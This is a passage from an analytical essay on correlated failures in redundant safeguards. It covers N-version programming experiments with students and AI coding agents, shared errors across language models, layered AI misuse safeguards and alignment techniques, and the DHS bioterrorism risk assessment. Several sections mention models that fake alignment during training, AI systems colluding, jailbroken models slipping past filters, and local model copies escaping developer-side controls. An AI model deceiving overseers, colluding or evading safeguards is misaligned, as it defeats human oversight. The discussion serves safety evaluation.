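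The method depends on failures being independent. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Testers can check this figure in a few months by running the programs on a million inputs, whereas checking a similar figure for a reactor would take a million years of operation.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

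Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students in graduate or final-year classes at two American universities write the same program from the same specification. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. The program was a simplified anti-missile system that decided from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every program so that the screening wouldn't weed out the mistakes they had in common.

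Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of 241 results wrong.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

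Some joint failures would happen by luck. To work out how many, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated the chance that more than one program would fail on the same input if their failures were independent:

P = 1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Over a million inputs, this gives about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic expresses the gap in standard deviations:

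z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here n is the number of inputs and K is the number of joint failures. The result was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

The excess of shared failures was even larger for some pairs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they both failed on 325.

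About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs, however. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the four failed on the same input only eight times.

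### The critics and the 1990 reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics argued that the students had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few, so a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already done their own testing, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one UCLA experiment failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson admitted that this comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have chosen difficult inputs.

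The critics also claimed a different result from a later UCLA study, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance testing and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the study counted faults, while a voting system depends on whether the programs fail at the same time. In their own experiment, many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the program. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence.

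The best answer to the critics is a NASA study in which researchers at four universities produced 20 programs using a method closely related to UCLA's. One of the critics took part in the analysis, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to blame the original result on a careless process. But both experiments used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that their result would hold for every application.

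They also didn't conclude that redundancy is useless. On average, a group of three of their programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been around 0.0001%, so assuming independence overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30. This matters most for systems that must be extremely reliable. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

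### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Programmers may work separately, but some inputs are difficult to handle correctly, and they are difficult for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the idea as a formula. Let a(x) be the chance that the first program fails on input x, and b(x) the chance that the second one does. Then:

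P(both fail) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E[a] and E[b] are the two programs' average failure rates over the inputs the system receives in use, so the first term is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The covariance Cov(a, b) is positive if inputs that are hard for one program also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their separate failure rates. This happens even though the programmers didn't copy each other and the programs fail independently on any given hard input. The beta factor that nuclear engineers use could record this excess, but the formula also shows that it arises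 because the same inputs are hard for both programs.

Littlewood and Miller pointed out that the covariance can also be negative. If the second team has to use a different method, it may find the first team's hard inputs easy and struggle with others. In the example, if the second program's hard inputs were a different 1%, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Methods that differ in this way are hard to find. Two teams with the same education may use different programming languages and still misunderstand the same piece of geometry.

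### The experiment again, with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

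The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had the same error. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference.

Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about N-version programming, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved much less on a typical program.

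The earlier experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, with programs written by twelve models in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and examined where the rest failed. In about two thirds of pairs, the programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The overlap was even larger on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed.

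A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. The vote achieved 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% of it when the same model wrote all five. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models helped, but asking the models for a more creative solution or for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

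### Do stronger models err more alike?

Two studies from 2025 found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

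Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions seemed to explain only a little of this trend.

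In the code study, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, although several programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also reports almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while the errors of a cluster of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. With so few tasks, however, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could easily be 0.3.

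The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers counted. Kim and colleagues started with questions that both models had got wrong, so their main figures don't show how often models are wrong together. Strong models might fail together less often but choose the same plausible wrong answer when they do. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to err alike, because models that agreed on the correct answer would both be marked wrong. It therefore seems too early to say that models in general err more alike as they improve, especially since the strongest models in the 2025 studies are now far behind the best.

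### From wrong answers to failed safeguards

A developer might use one AI model to refuse harmful requests, a second to check its answers and a third to monitor the account. An attacker has to get past all three, not just a majority, so an attack tree joins them with an AND gate, and the important measure is how often all three are wrong at once.

Some of the studies contain a figure like this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

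9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

So the nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

Results about majority voting can be misleading when applied to safeguards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but someone who wants the correct answer can't tell which model to believe. A developer with several safeguards can block anything that any of them flags, although every safeguard's false alarms then also block legitimate users.

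None of these studies tested safeguards under attack. They used fixed sets of questions, whereas an attacker can search for requests that several safeguards miss. In the earlier example, two programs failed together on one input in 10,000, but someone who submitted only hard inputs would defeat both one time in 100. The studies are good evidence against assuming independence, but we can't tell from them how often a particular pair of safeguards would fail together.

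That rate has to come from testing the pair together. Ghanem proposes testing an AI model that checks another model's code by comparing how often it misses flaws in that model's code with how often it misses flaws in code from elsewhere. The same comparison would work for a filter behind a model that refuses harmful requests. If the filter misses 5% of harmful answers in general but 40% of those from a jailbroken model, multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's general miss rate understates the risk by a factor of eight.

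Buying the second safeguard from another company may not be enough, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Ghanem expects more from controls that don't rely on a trained model's judgement, though they protect only against the faults they cover. The read-only database role in the MATRA example is one such control.

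### Ten layers that may share a weakness

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which are meant to stop an AI system from pursuing harmful aims of its own. They compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail together, that chance is 0.1, ten times the single technique's chance of failure.

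To see which is closer to the truth, they list seven conditions that could defeat an alignment technique, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. They then judge which of seven techniques each condition would defeat. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Using an AI model's ratings instead is vulnerable to the same five and to a sixth, that the two AI systems might collude. Supervising a strong model with a weaker one is vulnerable to the same six.

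Some combinations of safety techniques, such as AI debate and representation engineering, look less likely to fail together. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that a model uses for concepts such as honesty. The two clearly fail together only if a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training and applies them in new situations.

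These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The analysis is also inconsistent at times. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

The arithmetic applies equally to safeguards against misuse, but most of the table doesn't. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model. Deception and collusion concern an AI system's own goals, whereas a jailbroken model may be doing what its user asks. The problem of generalisation also applies to misuse, since developers use human and AI feedback to train models to refuse as well, and a jailbreak may work because the request is unlike anything in that training.

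Safeguards against misuse can also fail from a shared cause. Filters, account bans and monitoring all run on the developer's computers, so someone with their own copy of the model avoids all three.

### Safeguards that cover for each other

A model that anyone can download therefore needs built-in safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of safeguard on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using questions about harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One was filtering the training data so that the model never learned the topic. The other was circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

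Filtering was much harder to undo by retraining, and withstood 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. It caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. A filtered model could still use information that someone supplied, but circuit breaking reduced this. Models with both safeguards resisted some attacks better than models with only one, and did about as well on the other tests.

This is the kind of deliberate difference Littlewood and Miller had in mind, because one method keeps knowledge out and the other blocks its use. O'Brien and colleagues measured scores on biology questions, not how often attackers defeated both safeguards, so the results don't show how close the two come to failing independently. No defence in the study, alone or combined, withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

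## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: attackers who adapt

Safeguards that share no weakness can still reduce risk less than expected if attackers notice them and choose another route. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, in 2006. A presidential directive had called for an assessment every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS took its method from nuclear safety. Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, told reviewers that adapting event trees from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) released.

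### Treating decisions as chance

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. For each agent, analysts followed possible attacks through an event tree with 17 stages. Five stages covered the authorities' chances to detect or stop the attack, and the other 12 covered the attackers' choices. Every branch had a probability, which could depend on what had happened earlier in the tree. Most of the branches stood for someone making a decision, whereas a branch in a reactor study might stand for a valve sticking.

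No failure records existed for such decisions, so DHS asked experts to estimate the probabilities. The analysts turned each estimate into a range of possible values, drew 500 sets of values for each agent, and combined the chance of each scenario with the number of deaths it might cause. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so the results showed only relative risk.

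### What the review found wrong

DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's committee published its final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, in September 2008. The committee's main objection was that the analysts had put the attackers' choices into the model as fixed numbers. It argued that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Someone planning an attack considers the defences and what each option might achieve, so a model should calculate the choice from both.

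The National Research Council considered what would happen if scientists discovered that one agent was far more or less harmful than anyone had thought. The analysts would update the expected deaths, but the probability that attackers choose that agent would stay the same until someone asked the experts again, even though real attackers might change their minds as soon as they heard the news.

The committee also criticised the decision to give officials only relative risks. If a new alarm system cut the expected deaths from every agent by two thirds, the figures in the assessment would not change, so they would not help anyone decide whether to buy the alarms.

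There was an error in the mathematics too. The model allowed for repeated attacks, each of which escapes interception with probability λ. After a first success, the expected total number of attacks is:

1 / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.9, this gives ten attacks. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a corrected version that Battelle later supplied gave 91. The committee thought even the right formula would be unrealistic, because after one attack the government would change its defences and the other probabilities in the tree would no longer apply.

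The committee unanimously advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive threats.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Many other assessments of terrorism risk use a shorter formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage from a success. SaferAI's cyber models have much the same form, and Anthropic avoids this kind of multiplication when it scores accounts. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that such methods can be poor guides to where a defender should spend money, partly because the three factors can depend on one another.

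Suppose a guard is absent one day in ten and an intruder tries to get in one day in ten. An attempt succeeds if the guard is absent and fails otherwise. If the attempts are unrelated to the absences, break-ins happen on 1% of days. But if the intruder watches the building and tries only when the guard is away, break-ins happen on 10% of days, even though the average vulnerability and the number of attempts are the same.

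The formula still works, by the chain rule, if vulnerability means the chance of success on the days when the intruder tries, which is 100% for the intruder who watches. But an analyst can't fill in this number without knowing how the intruder decides when to try. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same point about attackers who wait for a good opportunity. A patient attacker makes fewer attempts but succeeds in a larger share of them, so two attackers facing identical defences can have different success rates.

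### What the attacker finds out

Brown and Cox also give an example in which the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. The attacker has the resources to carry out only one of two attacks. Everyone agrees that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or prepare lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Neither option changes an attack's chance of success.

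The attacker wants only to succeed, so B looks like the obvious choice, and a conventional analysis would tell the defender to prepare for B. But suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and find out whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise, the attacker switches to A, which has a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved by each defence is:

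Prepare for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Prepare for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Preparing for both is now better, even though nobody's original estimates were wrong. The table shows the expected deaths for each defence, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last column, the attacker can investigate both attacks, prefers A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.

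| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Prepare heavily for B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out doesn't know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means preparing for both. But if the attacker cannot investigate anything, preparing for both results in 60,000 more deaths than preparing for B.

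Brown and Cox's own numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks. They reason that the attacker then sometimes gives up. This does mean fewer attempts, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker can investigate only B, and higher than the 60% when the attacker can't investigate at all.

### When the records rank the attacks wrongly

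Records of real attacks might not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has data on more than 2,000 past attacks but doesn't know that some of the attackers were much better trained than others.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
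| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the better choice for both groups, but the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have nearly always used it. If the defender strengthens defences against A and the attackers move to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before.

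The 91% comes from just 11 attempts, so a careful analyst wouldn't rely on it. But B would still be the better choice for elite attackers even if only six of those attempts had succeeded. A more serious limitation is that the example works only if the attackers had been choosing badly for years and then improved because the defender pushed them. Such a reversal is possible, but the example doesn't show that it's common.

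An attacker might also respond to the risk assessment itself. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking, expects strong defences against the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too hard will choose the third, making the ranking wrong. DHS kept its results classified, which helps prevent this, but large defensive programmes are hard to hide.

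### Why this isn't a common-cause failure

In the reactor and software cases, each safeguard's failure rate could be accurate, and the only error could be in the product of those rates. A beta factor or a test of both safeguards at once can correct that error.

Neither would fix the bioterrorism tree, which can give a wrong answer even if no parts of it fail together. The probability of a branch changes when an attacker sees a defence and picks a different branch, like the burglar who learns that the safe can't be cut open and picks the lock instead. Whether an earthquake hits a reactor doesn't depend on where the generators are, but the National Research Council notes that terrorists may move from well-protected cities to less protected regions, or switch from hijacking planes to bombing them.

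The two problems also call for different evidence. More years of data on pump failures give a better estimate of how often pumps fail together, but a longer record of attacks on old defences may be little help in predicting how attackers will respond to new ones. A single system can have both problems if an attacker looks for a weakness that two safeguards share.

### Models of an attacker who chooses

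The National Research Council suggested several ways to model such an attacker. The cheapest is red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This can reveal weaknesses the defenders have overlooked, but it doesn't show them how to divide a budget between defences.

A decision tree requires the least change to the original model. The analyst keeps the probabilities for chance events, but at each of the attacker's choices, the model selects the branch with the highest expected damage. If a new defence lowers that branch's expected damage below another's, the model switches to the other branch.

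The most ambitious proposal also includes the defender's choices. The defender picks a set of defences d, the attacker sees them and picks an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with a response m, using whatever the earlier spending has paid for. The defender's problem is to find:

min over d of { max over a of [ damage(d, a) − max over m of mitigation(d, a, m) ] }

The defender first buys the defences that minimise the worst-case damage. The attacker then chooses the attack that does the most damage despite the defender's best response, and the defender makes that response. Budgets and technical limits restrict both sides. The calculation can also divide the attacker's effort among several attacks, and these shares replace the probabilities that experts would otherwise have to guess. Cox had recommended a simpler two-level version, in which the defender predicts the attacker's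 best response and plans accordingly.

This kind of model can also help a government decide what to keep secret. Hiding how well it could respond to an attack may be worthwhile if knowing this would change which target attackers choose, but there is little point if they would choose the same target either way.

The committee's last suggestion was to use game theory with many random versions of the possible losses and count how often each choice comes out best. This method takes into account attacks that are only slightly less attractive than the leading one. But nobody knew how long the calculation would take on a problem of realistic size.

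All of these models need information about what attackers want, and the committee's examples mostly assume that they want to cause as much damage as possible. The committee argued that this assumption is cautious, since an attacker with some other aim would do less harm. This is a good reason to treat the result as an upper limit on damage, but a weaker reason to base spending on it, because a government could spend heavily on defending against the worst attack while real attackers use an easier one.

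DHS (2008) made a similar objection in its reply to a draft of the review. Even after a decade of sophisticated modelling, the US government couldn't always predict how much damage an attack would do, so DHS thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists could. A better model would use the damage the attackers expect, but DHS pointed out that nobody had the data for this. The objection is strong, but it also applies to the experts who estimated the original probabilities, because they too had to guess what attackers believed.

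The reviewers weren't entirely neutral about the alternatives. The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, had developed the decision tree, and Gerald Brown, a committee member and later Cox's co-author, had helped develop the three-step model. The draft report said that the decision tree resolved all the major faults in the assessment. The final report says only that it has the potential to do so, and that perhaps none of the proposed models is a complete solution by itself.

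### The defence of expert estimates

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended the use of attack probabilities in a note that DHS released with its reply. They developed the argument with three colleagues in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), the article that Brown and Cox set out to answer. One of those colleagues, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment at DHS.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt agree that attack probabilities are the hardest part of the calculation and that they change when defences change. They propose a baseline in which experts estimate how likely each attack is, given today's defences and what they know of terrorists' aims and abilities. When the government considers a new defence, the experts estimate the probabilities again. An earlier study by von Winterfeldt did this for equipment that protects airliners from missiles, and allowed for the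 likelihood that the equipment would deter some attackers.

They also argue that comparisons are easier than absolute estimates. An expert may have no idea how likely a particular attack is in the next ten years but still have good reason to think it more likely than one that is much harder to carry out. They recommend using event trees alongside decision trees, game theory and other methods, rather than alone.

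This answers part of the criticism, because the probabilities are no longer fixed if experts re-estimate all of them each time someone proposes a defence. But each biological agent has thousands of probabilities, so DHS could hardly have done this for every option it might want to compare. Re-estimating also doesn't account for Brown and Cox's attacker who investigates before choosing, unless the experts think to ask what that attacker might learn.

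The disagreement is largely about whether people can do this kind of reasoning in their heads. DHS said the model did include intelligent attackers, because intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and likely decisions when they gave their estimates. It reported that one committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. The National Research Council doubted that anyone could do it reliably for such a complicated process and saw no evidence that the experts had. It also noted that, according to the documents, most of these experts came from Battelle. Brown and Cox go further. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to argue that experts do slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what other nations and leaders will do.

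Ezell and von Winterfeldt also asked seven specialists in risk and decision analysis about the method. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other approaches rather than abandon probabilities. Their answers are decent evidence against rejecting the method altogether, but weaker evidence about the 2006 assessment, which some of the seven may not have known. DHS had also commissioned the exercise to answer its critics.

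### What DHS changed

DHS rejected the advice to stop using the assessment. It objected that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that the main facts hadn't changed since. It also said that a simpler analysis, done in parallel, had confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. That agreement is much less reassuring if the same experts supplied the judgements for both analyses.

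DHS admitted only one of the mathematical errors, the one in the formula for repeated attacks. It said that the error had no effect on the results because the assessment presented only relative risks. This is correct if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same amount, but it also illustrates the committee's complaint, because leaving out the absolute figures made it harder for readers to notice the error in them.

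For the 2008 assessment, DHS corrected the formula and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It kept the relative risks, which it said White House officials had wanted, but calculated them in a new way. It deferred most work on other attacker models to the 2009 budget year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates.

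The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined how DHS was using its assessments of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004, but they had directly informed only two of 12 plans for responding to an attack. Officials said the assessments had provided background information for another seven. The planners who used them directly thought they were more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. This gives some support to the assessments but little to their attack probabilities, because a plan for treating casualties depends more on how many people an attack would harm than on how likely terrorists are to choose it.
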